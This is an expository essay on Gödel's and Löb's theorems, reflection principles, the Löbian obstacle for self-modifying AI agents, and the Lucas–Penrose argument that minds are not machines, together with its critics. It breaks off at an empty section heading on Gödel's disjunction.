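# Gödel's and Löb's Theorems and Human Self-Trust: Are People Limited in the Way Formal Reasoners Are?

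## Gödel's theorems, Löb's theorem and trust in one's own reasoning

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem are results in mathematical logic about what a system of axioms can prove, especially about itself. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his two theorems in 1931. According to the first, any consistent system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, meaning that it can prove neither the statement nor its negation. According to the second, no such system can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which the German logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is stronger. For any statement φ, such a system can prove "if φ has a proof in this system, then φ" only when it can already prove φ.

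People seem to differ from formal reasoners here. A mathematician who finishes a proof takes the result to be true, and she would say in advance that whatever she proves next year will be true too, apparently without harm. Some thinkers, most famously J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, have concluded from Gödel's work that human minds can do something no machine can. Their critics reply that a theorem about formal systems doesn't apply to people until someone shows that people meet its conditions.

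A summary can easily omit those conditions. Wolchover's (2026) recent summary for general readers, *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, says that no finite set of axioms can be complete, because some true statements will not follow from it. That is correct, but the first theorem also covers systems with infinitely many axioms, and it shows only that the statements do not follow from those particular axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading the theorem as a proof that some truths are unprovable in every system. Any statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another, if only because the other system has it as an axiom.

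### Formal systems and what a machine can list

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A computer can therefore check any alleged proof. The system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything in its language, including 0 = 1.

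The two most important systems here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine. ZFC is far stronger than PA, and more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. The theorems apply only to systems with enough arithmetic. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, is complete. From here on, "system" means a formal system that includes PA or, like ZFC, one into which PA can be translated.

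A Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, can list the theorems of any formal system. It runs through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a proof in the system, and prints the last line of every string that passes. Every theorem is eventually printed, and nothing else is. Conversely, if a machine can list a set of statements, then those statements and everything that follows from them by logic are the theorems of some formal system. This connection is why a theorem about axioms bears on mechanism, which in this debate is the thesis that some computer program could list everything that an idealised human mathematician can prove.

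A program that lists a system's theorems doesn't always provide a way to decide whether a given statement is a theorem. If the statement has not appeared after a billion steps, it may still appear later, and no step of the program shows that it won't. If the system were consistent and complete, one could decide by waiting until the program listed either the statement or its negation. But no consistent system that includes PA has a decision procedure for its theorems, so no such system is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this gap between listable and decidable sets as the essence, at the most abstract level, of the first incompleteness theorem.

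### Provability as a piece of arithmetic

Gödel's central device was a code that assigns a number to each symbol and combines these into a single number for each formula and each proof. Whether the number n codes a proof of the formula with code m is then a question about two numbers that a mechanical check can settle. PA is strong enough to prove the correct result of every such check, whether positive or negative.

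For a formal system S, S ⊢ φ means that S proves φ, and □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in S". Strictly, □φ contains a numeral for the code of φ, not φ itself. S ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to confuse. S ⊢ φ is a fact about S, which someone can establish by producing the proof. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that S may or may not prove, and an unsound system can prove □φ even though no proof of φ exists.

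Everything that follows depends on the three derivability conditions. Löb (1955) stated them in nearly their current standard form in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they replaced a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939.

- P1: if S ⊢ φ, then S ⊢ □φ. Whatever S proves, S also proves to be provable.
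- P2: S ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). S proves that if an implication and its antecedent both have proofs, so does the consequent.
- P3: S ⊢ □φ → □□φ. S proves that if φ has a proof, then it is provable that φ has a proof.

The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why PA satisfies conditions P1–P3. For P1, one computes the code of the proof of φ, and PA can then verify that it codes a proof of φ. For P2, one joins the two proofs and adds one line. P3 requires carrying out the argument for P1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages. P1 applies only to sentences S has proved, and does not say that S proves φ → □φ, "if φ is true then φ is provable". If φ is true but has no proof in S, that conditional is false, and a system that proves only truths will not prove it.

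### The two incompleteness theorems

The last ingredient is the diagonal lemma, or fixed-point lemma. For any property A that the language can express of code numbers, a mechanical recipe yields a sentence D such that S proves D ↔ A(code of D). Apply it to the property of having no proof and the result is the Gödel sentence G, for which

S ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Popular accounts paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The paraphrase is helpful, but the lemma provides only a proof in S that G and ¬□G have the same truth value.

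Suppose that S proves G. Then, by P1, S proves □G. But S also proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it proves ¬□G and is inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. Since no proof of G exists, ¬□G is true, and so is G. If a consistent S proved ¬G, it would prove □G, "some number codes a proof of G", while also proving of each number that it does not code one. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel assumed something a little stronger. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency suffices. With his improvement, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent system of the relevant kind leaves some sentence undecided.

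The argument about minds depends on concluding that G is true, which requires assuming that S is consistent. Without that assumption, one can conclude only that if S is consistent, then G is true.

S can prove that conditional too. The reasoning is elementary, and P1–P3 are enough to reproduce it inside S. Let Con(S) be the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses the consistency of S. Then

S ⊢ Con(S) → ¬□G.

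If S proves Con(S), then S also proves ¬□G, and hence G. But a system that proves its own Gödel sentence is inconsistent, so no consistent S proves Con(S). This is the second incompleteness theorem. Formalized Formal Logic, a library of computer-checked proofs, includes both this theorem and the fixed-point lemma.

The result depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic. Rosser devised a formula that picks out the same theorems as □ if S is consistent, but S easily proves the "consistency" sentence built from it. His formula does not satisfy all the derivability conditions.

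Even if a system S, such as PA, could prove its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone who doubted S, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The second theorem's main effect was to defeat Hilbert's plan to establish the consistency of strong theories such as ZFC from within a much weaker and safer one, since a fragment of ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC) if ZFC itself cannot. The theorem concerns only proofs in S, so it does not exclude a convincing argument for the consistency of S from outside S.

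### Consistent, sound, and reflection

Someone who vouches for her own reasoning could mean one of several things. She might mean that she never contradicts herself, which for a formal system S is the claim Con(S). Or she might mean that everything she proves is true. Logicians call a system with that property sound, and soundness is much stronger than consistency.

A system can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the new system is too, because it could be inconsistent only if PA proved Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so the system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA when there is no such number.

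Soundness has an awkward feature: S cannot state its own. "Everything S proves is true" uses the word "true", and Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of S can behave as a truth predicate for that same language, on pain of contradiction. What S can state is a separate sentence for each φ:

□φ → φ.

The reflection principle for a formal system S is the infinite family of sentences of the form "if S proves P, then P", one for each sentence P of the language. For example, if S proves Fermat's last theorem, then no positive integers a, b, c and n > 2 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Together, these sentences serve in place of the claim that S is sound, without mentioning truth.

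Consistency is one member of the family. When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since S refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent in S to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(S). So reflection implies consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem a consistent S fails to prove at least one instance of reflection. The theorem leaves open how many other instances S can prove, and whether the failures are confined to 0 = 1 and a few contrived sentences like G.

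### Löb's theorem and its proof

It is not confined to them. Löb's theorem states:

if S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, since a system that proves φ also proves every sentence of the form "if ψ, then φ". The Löbian limit is therefore that S proves the reflection sentence for φ exactly when it proves φ itself, in which case the reflection sentence is unnecessary.

Löb's theorem came out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. He wanted to know whether the counterpart of Gödel's sentence, a sentence H for which S proves H ↔ □H, is provable in S. By Löb's theorem it is, since S proves □H → H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Löb credited the general form of the theorem to the anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

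To prove Löb's theorem, assume that S ⊢ □φ → φ. By the fixed-point lemma, S proves some sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ, so ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The rest of the proof is a line-by-line derivation.

1. S ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. S ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. S ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. S ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
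5. S ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. S ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. S ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. S ⊢ □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. S ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S ⊢ ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. S ⊢ □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. S ⊢ φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ and show that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The assumption is used only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. S has then proved that if ψ is provable, then φ. This conditional is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ, and φ follows.

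The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves Con(S), that is, ¬□(0 = 1). Then S also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a conditional with a false antecedent holds. By Löb's theorem, S proves 0 = 1. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out that the argument works for any predicate that meets the derivability conditions, not just the usual provability formula.

The limit applies to ordinary mathematical theorems as well as to 0 = 1. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach zero. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1944, but it uses methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the theorem. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore cannot prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". Yet that conditional is true, and its truth seems a minimal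 requirement for a system of arithmetic.

The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), notes that Löb's proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence of the form "if this sentence is true, then φ" to derive any φ one likes, such as "Julius Caesar was a frog". The usual response is to accept Löb's proof and blame the paradox on an unrestricted notion of truth. Priest finds this uncomfortable, since every instance of □φ → φ is true if the axioms are sound, and seems to be true by the meaning of "prove". He points to systems of arithmetic that do prove every instance. These systems contain contradictions, but their logic stops the contradictions from making everything provable. To do this, the logic abandons modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B". That is a lot to give up, and anyone who keeps ordinary logic and the three conditions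 is subject to Löb's limit.

### Reflection for another system and reflection for oneself

Löb's theorem leaves room for a stronger theory to express trust in PA. Let □ₚ stand for provability in PA, and let PA⁺ be PA with every sentence of the form □ₚφ → φ, known as reflection for PA, added as an axiom. If PA is sound, all these axioms are true, so PA⁺ is sound too. It is also stronger than PA, since it proves Con(PA). But Löb's theorem applies to PA⁺ as well, so PA⁺ cannot prove reflection for itself. Its new axioms cover only proofs from the axioms of PA, not proofs that use the new axioms. Reflection for PA⁺ can be added in turn, and the process repeated, but each resulting theory still cannot prove reflection for itself.

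Now try to do it in one go. Let T be a system that extends PA and has among its axioms □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in T, these very axioms included. There is nothing wrong with the definition. The fixed-point lemma allows a set of axioms to refer to the system that it defines. But one of the axioms is

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1,

and Löb's theorem delivers 0 = 1 immediately. It is instructive to watch it happen. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, the sentence ψ in the proof is equivalent to □ψ → 0 = 1, which is to say ¬□ψ, so ψ is simply the Gödel sentence of T. Line 7 gives □ψ → □(0 = 1), and the axiom turns this into ¬□ψ. Hence T proves ψ. By P1 it then proves □ψ, and it has contradicted itself. A single instance of reflection did all the damage, and T would have been just as inconsistent had its designer left out the rest.

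So if PA is sound, PA⁺ is consistent, but T is inconsistent regardless. Their definitions differ only in which system the box refers to.

### The Löbian obstacle

The difference matters in practice to anyone designing a machine that acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled AI systems that may build successors or rewrite themselves, and looked for agents that would approve the construction of agents much like themselves, including in their goals. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in S that the action serves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It could naturally argue that the successor will act only if it has proved in S that its action serves the goal, and therefore that the action will serve the goal. This argument infers φ from □φ. The first agent must make that inference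 in S, in advance, without having seen the successor's proofs, and Löb's theorem blocks it unless the first agent can already prove φ for itself. The argument does work if the successor reasons in a weaker system that S can prove sound, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises for agents that require a proof before they act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive result for such agents, and the paper sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility.

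### The same question about a person

A person might say "what I can prove is true". If she means only the theorems of PA or ZFC, her position is like that of PA⁺: she endorses a system from one step outside it, and no theorem rules this out. But she also means whatever she can prove by any other method she accepts, and she accepts this very principle, so her position looks like that of T.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows how odd the consequences would be if Löb's theorem applied to a person's beliefs. Suppose that her mathematical beliefs are consistent with PA, that a mechanical procedure decides which sentences are among them, and that she can describe them to herself using that procedure. Then "follows in PA from what I believe" satisfies the derivability conditions, and Löb's theorem applies to it. She can therefore believe that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from her beliefs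 only if it does follow from them. Most people would say they believe that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from their beliefs, and this does not commit them to 1 + 1 = 3. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. They become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, which people plainly can think about, and Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot be logics of human knowledge.

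If that conclusion is right, the models are at fault. Lucas and Penrose instead reject the idea that a person is a machine at all. A person may also be more like T than she realises, and her trust in her own proofs may be a mistake that happens to do no harm in practice. Is a person who says "what I can prove is true" in the same position as a formal system that contains reflection for itself?

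## Lucas's argument that a mind can outdo any given machine

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's first theorem proves a person is not a formal system. He would therefore have said that people are not limited in the way formal reasoners are. According to Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, the logician Emil Post considered the argument well before Lucas and decided that it failed, writing in 1941 that all that follows is that a man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can. Alan Turing mentioned the argument in 1950 and attached little importance to it. Lucas defended it without reservation and was still defending it in the 1990s.

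### The argument in steps

1. A machine has a fixed, finite stock of basic operations and starting assumptions. Written down as rules and axioms, they make up a formal system S, and the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of S.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, so S is strong enough for Gödel's theorem. S must also be consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything and people do not assert everything.
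3. S therefore has a Gödel sentence G that it does not prove, and the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So a person can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. Steps 1 to 5 work for any machine whatever. So the mind is not a machine.

Lucas's argument also covers a machine that chooses at random among the moves its rules permit. The theorems of S are then everything the machine might produce.

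Few critics dispute step 1, provided that "machine" means something that can do no more than a Turing machine. Lucas wrote that if someone built a device complicated enough to answer the Gödel question correctly, it would no longer count as a machine, and its builder would have made a mind. Krajewski points out that this could turn the dispute into one about the word "machine". The claim is interesting only if a machine is anything that follows rules of Turing's kind, however well it performs.

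Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once. Mechanism is the view that some single machine can do everything the mind can, so to refute it he only has to show that for each machine there is a sentence that the mind can establish and that machine cannot. The sentence may differ from machine to machine and may be quite trivial. Similarly, every number has a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others. Lucas described the contest as a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine, and Lucas then finds the sentence it cannot establish.

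Lucas later said that his argument should be read this way. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he first read to a conference in Brighton in 1990, Lucas (2003) offers "a schema for constructing a disproof" of whichever mechanist thesis someone proposes, rather than a single proof that minds are better than machines. The schema combines a strict argument against the particular machine proposed with what he calls hand-waving, which is meant to persuade bystanders that a similar argument will always be available. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, Lucas (2003) complains that most critics had attacked a more sweeping argument than the one he gave. He had also conceded to an earlier critic, in *Satan stultified*, that the argument isn't purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises.

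The schema is more modest, but it still has to establish step 6. If Lucas could defeat only the machines that people have proposed, mechanism could still be true, because the mind might be a machine that nobody has proposed.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

When Lucas first tried the argument on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in a bar in Princeton, Putnam objected to step 4. Gödel's reasoning, which S can reproduce, establishes only Con(S) → G, and to get from there to G a person has to know that S is consistent. The retrospect puts Putnam's point as a difference between two claims:

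- A person can see that if S is consistent, then G is true.
- If S is consistent, then a person can see that G is true.

Putnam grants the first claim, but Lucas needs the second.

Lucas replies that the mechanist must supply the missing premise. Anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be able to say whether it can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent, and Lucas dismisses it. If the mechanist says no, there is a sentence the machine does not prove, so the machine is consistent. G is therefore true, and Lucas can assert it while the machine cannot.

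This reasoning is valid if the mechanist has correctly said whether the machine is consistent, but the mechanist may not know. The logician Hao Wang pointed out that no mechanical procedure correctly sorts all machines into consistent and inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that one can sometimes tell even if one cannot always tell, and that a mechanist who doesn't know has not done his homework. But mechanism is the view that a machine matching the mind exists, and that could be true even if no mechanist knew whether the machine is consistent.

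Suppose the mechanist does know, and tells Lucas. Lucas now has information that he did not work out himself and that the machine lacks. If someone gives it to the machine as an extra axiom, the machine proves G in one step. Lucas would say that the extra axiom makes it a different machine. But by that standard, it is hard to see why Lucas is still the same mind after hearing the answer.

He also thinks that people can know a system is consistent by arguing from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did when he proved the consistency of PA. Such a proof puts a person in the position of PA⁺. But the system in Lucas's argument, S, is supposed to contain everything he can prove, including whatever he proves by stepping outside PA. If the mechanist is right about S, and Lucas proves Con(S), then S proves Con(S) and is therefore inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose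 Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* likewise says that one can step outside PA, but that it isn't clear anyone can step outside herself. Lucas partly acknowledged this in 1961, when he wrote that a mind that was a machine could not conclude that it was consistent, but that no such restriction follows for a mind that isn't a machine. He was right, but he can't use this point until he has shown that the mind isn't a machine.

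A simpler, related argument is that I know I am consistent, no consistent machine can prove its own consistency, and so I am not a consistent machine. The argument depends on what "know" means. When pressed, Lucas said that knowledge requires adequate backing but not infallibility. Martin Davis, a logician and mechanist, would not claim even that much about arithmetic. He wrote that he would be very sceptical of a supposed proof that PA is inconsistent, but would not say he knew it to be wrong (reported in De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, *Martin Davis*, 2025). If adequate backing is enough, Lucas's argument fails, because Gödel's theorem stops a consistent machine from proving Con(S) but not from gathering good evidence for it.

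Lucas could reply that the list of everything the machine asserts, on whatever grounds, is also the output of a machine, so Gödel's theorem applies to this longer list. He said something like this in 1961 about a machine that adopts unproved conjectures and drops them when they lead to trouble. But this reply doesn't answer Putnam's objection, because the machine's list then has to be compared with everything Lucas asserts on whatever grounds, including his own consistency. If a machine could produce Lucas's list, he would be in the position of T, the system that contains reflection for itself.

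### Whether people are consistent at all

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so step 3 would not apply to people.

People do contradict themselves, but Lucas answers that their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine that normally works. When people notice a contradiction, they give up one side of it, whereas an inconsistent system would keep both and go on to assert anything at all. Lucas also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency with a special rule, such as discarding the longer proof whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation. He rejects this machine as irrational because it accepts a form of argument in one place and refuses it in another merely to avoid an unwelcome result. This is a fair account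 of good reasoning, but mechanism, in the form Lucas set out to refute, claims only that a machine could produce the same results as a mind, and it could do so by an inelegant method.

The harder case is a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Mathematicians once freely assumed that every property determines a set, which turned out to be contradictory. Krajewski notes that ordinary mathematics carried on much as before. Nobody had been asserting that 0 = 1, because although an inconsistent system can prove any statement, someone still has to find the derivation. So the fact that people are selective about what they assert is weak evidence that they are consistent.

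By 1990 Lucas had conceded that the Gödelian argument could not rule out that the mind is a machine with an inconsistency too deep to be revealed in a lifetime. He relied instead on the more general consideration that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. He argued that a mechanist who says all minds are inconsistent undermines his own arguments for mechanism.

Krajewski rejects Lucas's argument but agrees with him that taking such an inconsistency seriously makes rational debate impossible. That seems too strong. The contradiction in early set theory did not discredit the proofs in elementary number theory that people had given before it was discovered, and a mechanist needs only the principles he actually uses. Even if we have to assume something in order to think, it may still be false.

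Lucas also claimed that Gödel's results would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself. Putnam later denied this, and he was right. A program could print statements and sometimes withdraw them. Any statement it has not yet withdrawn may be withdrawn later, so watching the program does not let us list the statements it will never withdraw. Those statements need not be the theorems of any formal system.

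### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, did not defend mechanism, but he doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. He offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." It is false if Lucas can consistently assert it and true if he cannot, in which case everybody except Lucas can consistently say so. Lucas therefore seems to have the same kind of limitation he finds in every machine.

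Lucas generally answers such critics by saying that he never claimed minds have no limitations, only that each machine differs from the mind in some respect. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was claiming superiority. Also, G is an ordinary statement about numbers, whereas the truth of Whiteley's sentence depends on what one means by "assert". Like the liar's "this statement is untrue", Whiteley's sentence may fail to state anything definite.

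Still, Whiteley's example weakens the inference from step 3 to step 5. Someone else can assert the sentence about Lucas, and nobody concludes from this that she and Lucas are different kinds of thing. Lucas has trouble with the sentence because it is about him. A machine's failure to assert its own Gödel sentence could be just as uninformative about what kind of thing it is.

### Adding the missing sentences

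The mechanist can add G to the machine as an axiom. Lucas replies that the result is a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. The mechanist can then add what Lucas calls a Gödelizing operator, a rule that adds the Gödel sentence of the original system S₀, then that of the enlarged system S₁, and so on without end. The system with all these axioms is called S_ω. Because a finite rule generates its axioms, a computer can still list its theorems, and S_ω has a Gödel sentence too. The mechanist can add that sentence and begin again. The systems are now labelled with the transfinite ordinals ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, which continue the count beyond the finite numbers.

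I. J. Good and Douglas Hofstadter thought that Lucas would eventually get stuck here. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had proved that no mechanical method names all the ordinals in question, so naming new ones sometimes takes invention, and a person might run out of ideas. Lucas answered that the mechanist has to do the naming, while he himself only has to take one more step from whatever system the mechanist gives him. He is right that however much the mechanist adds to a machine, it will still have a Gödel sentence if it is consistent.

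But a computer can take any machine's program as input and print that machine's Gödel sentence. Judson Webb, defending mechanism, used this to pose a dilemma. If Lucas's method is definite enough for him to be sure that it always works, a machine can carry it out, and if it isn't, he has not shown that it always works. Lucas accepted that a machine could perform each single refutation, but he thought it would miss the general insight that there will always be another, which people can reach once they have "got the hang" of the argument. He compared the mechanist to a finitist, someone who rejects mathematical induction and so can check "0 has the property", "1 has the property" and so on but never reaches "every number has it".

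The comparison doesn't help him much. Induction is among the axioms of PA, so machines can use it too. PA also proves that every consistent system of the relevant kind fails to prove its Gödel sentence. The machine still lacks the knowledge that the particular system it is given is consistent, and a person who understands Gödel's method may lack it too. Krajewski's example is NF, a set theory of W. V. Quine's whose consistency logicians had not settled when Krajewski wrote. Reflecting on Gödel's proof from outside NF would not have settled the question.

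Anyone who keeps adding Gödel sentences relies at each stage on more than the consistency of the stage before. For example, PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but adding its own Gödel sentence to it produces a contradiction. Turing, and later Solomon Feferman, studied transfinite sequences of such additions. They found that every true sentence of the same logical form as G becomes provable at some stage, but which stage depends on how one describes the ordinals. Stewart Shapiro concluded that these results support neither mechanism nor Lucas.

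### How much a mind has to produce

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis asked what exactly Lucas claims to be able to do. "Lucas arithmetic" is PA plus every Gödel sentence that correct use of Lucas's method would add. Lewis accepted that these sentences are true and that no Turing machine can produce exactly this collection. If Lucas could produce all of it, he would not be a machine. But verifying that a sentence belongs to Lucas arithmetic may require verifying that infinitely many axioms of some earlier system also belong, and Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas can do that in general.

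Lucas replied that he needs only a "small, relevant part" of Lucas arithmetic, since a single theorem that a person can see to be true and the machine cannot produce is enough to refute the mechanist.

A single theorem is enough to refute the proposal that a mind is one particular machine. But some other machine can print that theorem, or any finite collection of sentences. To refute mechanism, the same mind must be able to supply a suitable sentence for every machine, and there must be no machine that can print all the sentences the mind can supply. Lucas is right that the sentence may vary with the machine, but he sometimes writes as if he therefore needed only one.

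David Boyer objected in 1983 that everything Lucas says in his life, or Fred Astaire dances in his, is finite, and that a machine could reproduce all of it afterward. Lucas replied that it would be easy to outwit him once he was dead, but that the question is whether a machine could copy him while he was alive and still able to do many different things.

Lucas has the stronger argument here. A recording can reproduce any finite performance, so if mechanism meant only that a machine can do this, it would be trivially true and we would learn nothing about minds from it. Mechanism has to be about what a person could do. But then the person in the argument is idealised. The actual Lucas could not read a program long enough to model his own brain, let alone compute its Gödel sentence, though he thought other mathematicians and computers could help him. Assuming away death and shortage of paper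 seems harmless enough. But Lucas must also assume away error, and Putnam questioned whether a human reasoner without her errors would be consistent, and whether she could know it.

### Krajewski's inconsistency theorem

These objections leave open whether a cleverer version of the method might avoid them. Krajewski has a theorem that rules out a large class of such versions, without assuming anything about whether people are consistent. Let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be a fixed list of all Turing machines, and let S(Mₙ) be the set of arithmetical sentences that Mₙ "proves", in whatever sense. Krajewski makes four assumptions about an anti-mechanist's method for responding to machines.

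- The mechanist's machine is equivalent to a Turing machine, and the anti-mechanist can learn its number n on the list.
- The method gives a response, F(n), whenever S(Mₙ) is consistent. It may or may not respond to inconsistent machines.
- If S(Mₙ) is consistent, F(n) is an arithmetical sentence that is not in S(Mₙ). It needn't be a Gödel sentence, and it needn't even be true.
- F is computable: the number n fixes the response in advance, and a program could work it out.

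The theorem is that the set A of all the responses is inconsistent.

To prove it, suppose that A is consistent. Since F is computable, a machine can list A by running the method on more and more numbers for longer and longer. This machine is Mₖ for some k, so S(Mₖ) = A. Since A is consistent, the method gives a response F(k) that is not in S(Mₖ), which is A. But F(k) is one of the responses, so it is in A. This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent.

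The proof doesn't use Gödel's theorem, so it also covers methods that rely on other unprovability results, including ones nobody has discovered yet. It doesn't show which of the responses conflict. In Lucas's own version, where F(n) is the Gödel sentence Gₙ, the problem comes from responding to an inconsistent machine. No program can list exactly the consistent machines, so a computable method that responds to all of them also responds to some inconsistent machine Mₙ. That machine proves everything, including Gₙ, so some number codes its proof of Gₙ, and simple arithmetic can verify this. But Gₙ is equivalent to the statement that no number codes such a proof, so simple arithmetic refutes Gₙ, which the anti-mechanist has asserted.

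Lucas would surely reject the assumption that F is computable. By the 1990s he was describing his method as a style of argument that an intelligent person can adapt to new cases but that is too loosely specified for anyone to program. Krajewski replies that applying Gödel's theorem to a given machine is a definite mathematical step, and that if Lucas's responses are not computable, he has assumed the non-mechanical power he set out to prove. Lucas may still have this power, but he needs another reason for thinking so, because Gödel's construction is computable.

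He could instead respond only when a mechanist has vouched for the machine's consistency. If mechanists vouch only for consistent machines, he will never contradict himself. But he will leave some consistent machines unanswered unless mechanists can recognise every consistent machine, which no mechanical procedure can do. If he assumes they can, he is assuming that mechanists have a non-mechanical power in order to prove that people have one.

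The theorem leaves it possible that the mind is not a machine. According to Krajewski, Gödel's results exclude a mind that is equivalent to a consistent machine and can also prove the sentence expressing that machine's consistency. He imagines a robot called Luke, who evolved over a long line of robots on the moon and whose mathematical abilities happen to match Lucas's exactly. Luke could say of Lucas whatever Lucas says of him, and would probably be just as confident that he could outdo any human mind. If so, Lucas's confidence is not evidence that he differs from Luke.

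Lucas could avoid ending up in contradiction by responding to each machine with its Gödel sentence and withdrawing the response if the machine ever proves a contradiction. Every inconsistent machine eventually does, so in the long run only true responses remain. This is close to what he meant in 1961 by a resolve to root out inconsistencies as they appear. But a computer could follow the same policy by running all the machines on the list a few steps at a time. The responses it never withdrew would form a set that no machine can list.

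## Gödel's own conclusion: minds exceed machines, or some problems are beyond people

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he drew a weaker conclusion, now known as Gödel's disjunction. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems, meaning problems that no proof a human mind can conceive would settle. Gödel allowed that both alternatives might be true, and he called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

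Gödel used "finite machine" to mean a Turing machine. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, traces how Gödel came to regard Turing's machines as the most satisfactory way to define a finite procedure. That definition extended his theorems to every formal system with enough arithmetic, and he could then ask what they imply about people.

### Diophantine problems

A Diophantine problem asks about the whole-number solutions of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, and anyone can find it by trying one pair of numbers after another. If an equation has no solution, the search never ends, and only a proof can show that there is none. So if people could never settle whether some equation has a solution, it would have none, and they would be unable to prove that.

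Gödel's own problems used equations with parameters and asked whether there is a solution for every value of the parameters. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a theorem, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, which shows that equations without parameters are enough. For every formal system S, there is an equation that has a solution exactly if S is inconsistent, so Con(S) is equivalent to the statement that this equation has no solution.

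### The proof and its idealisations

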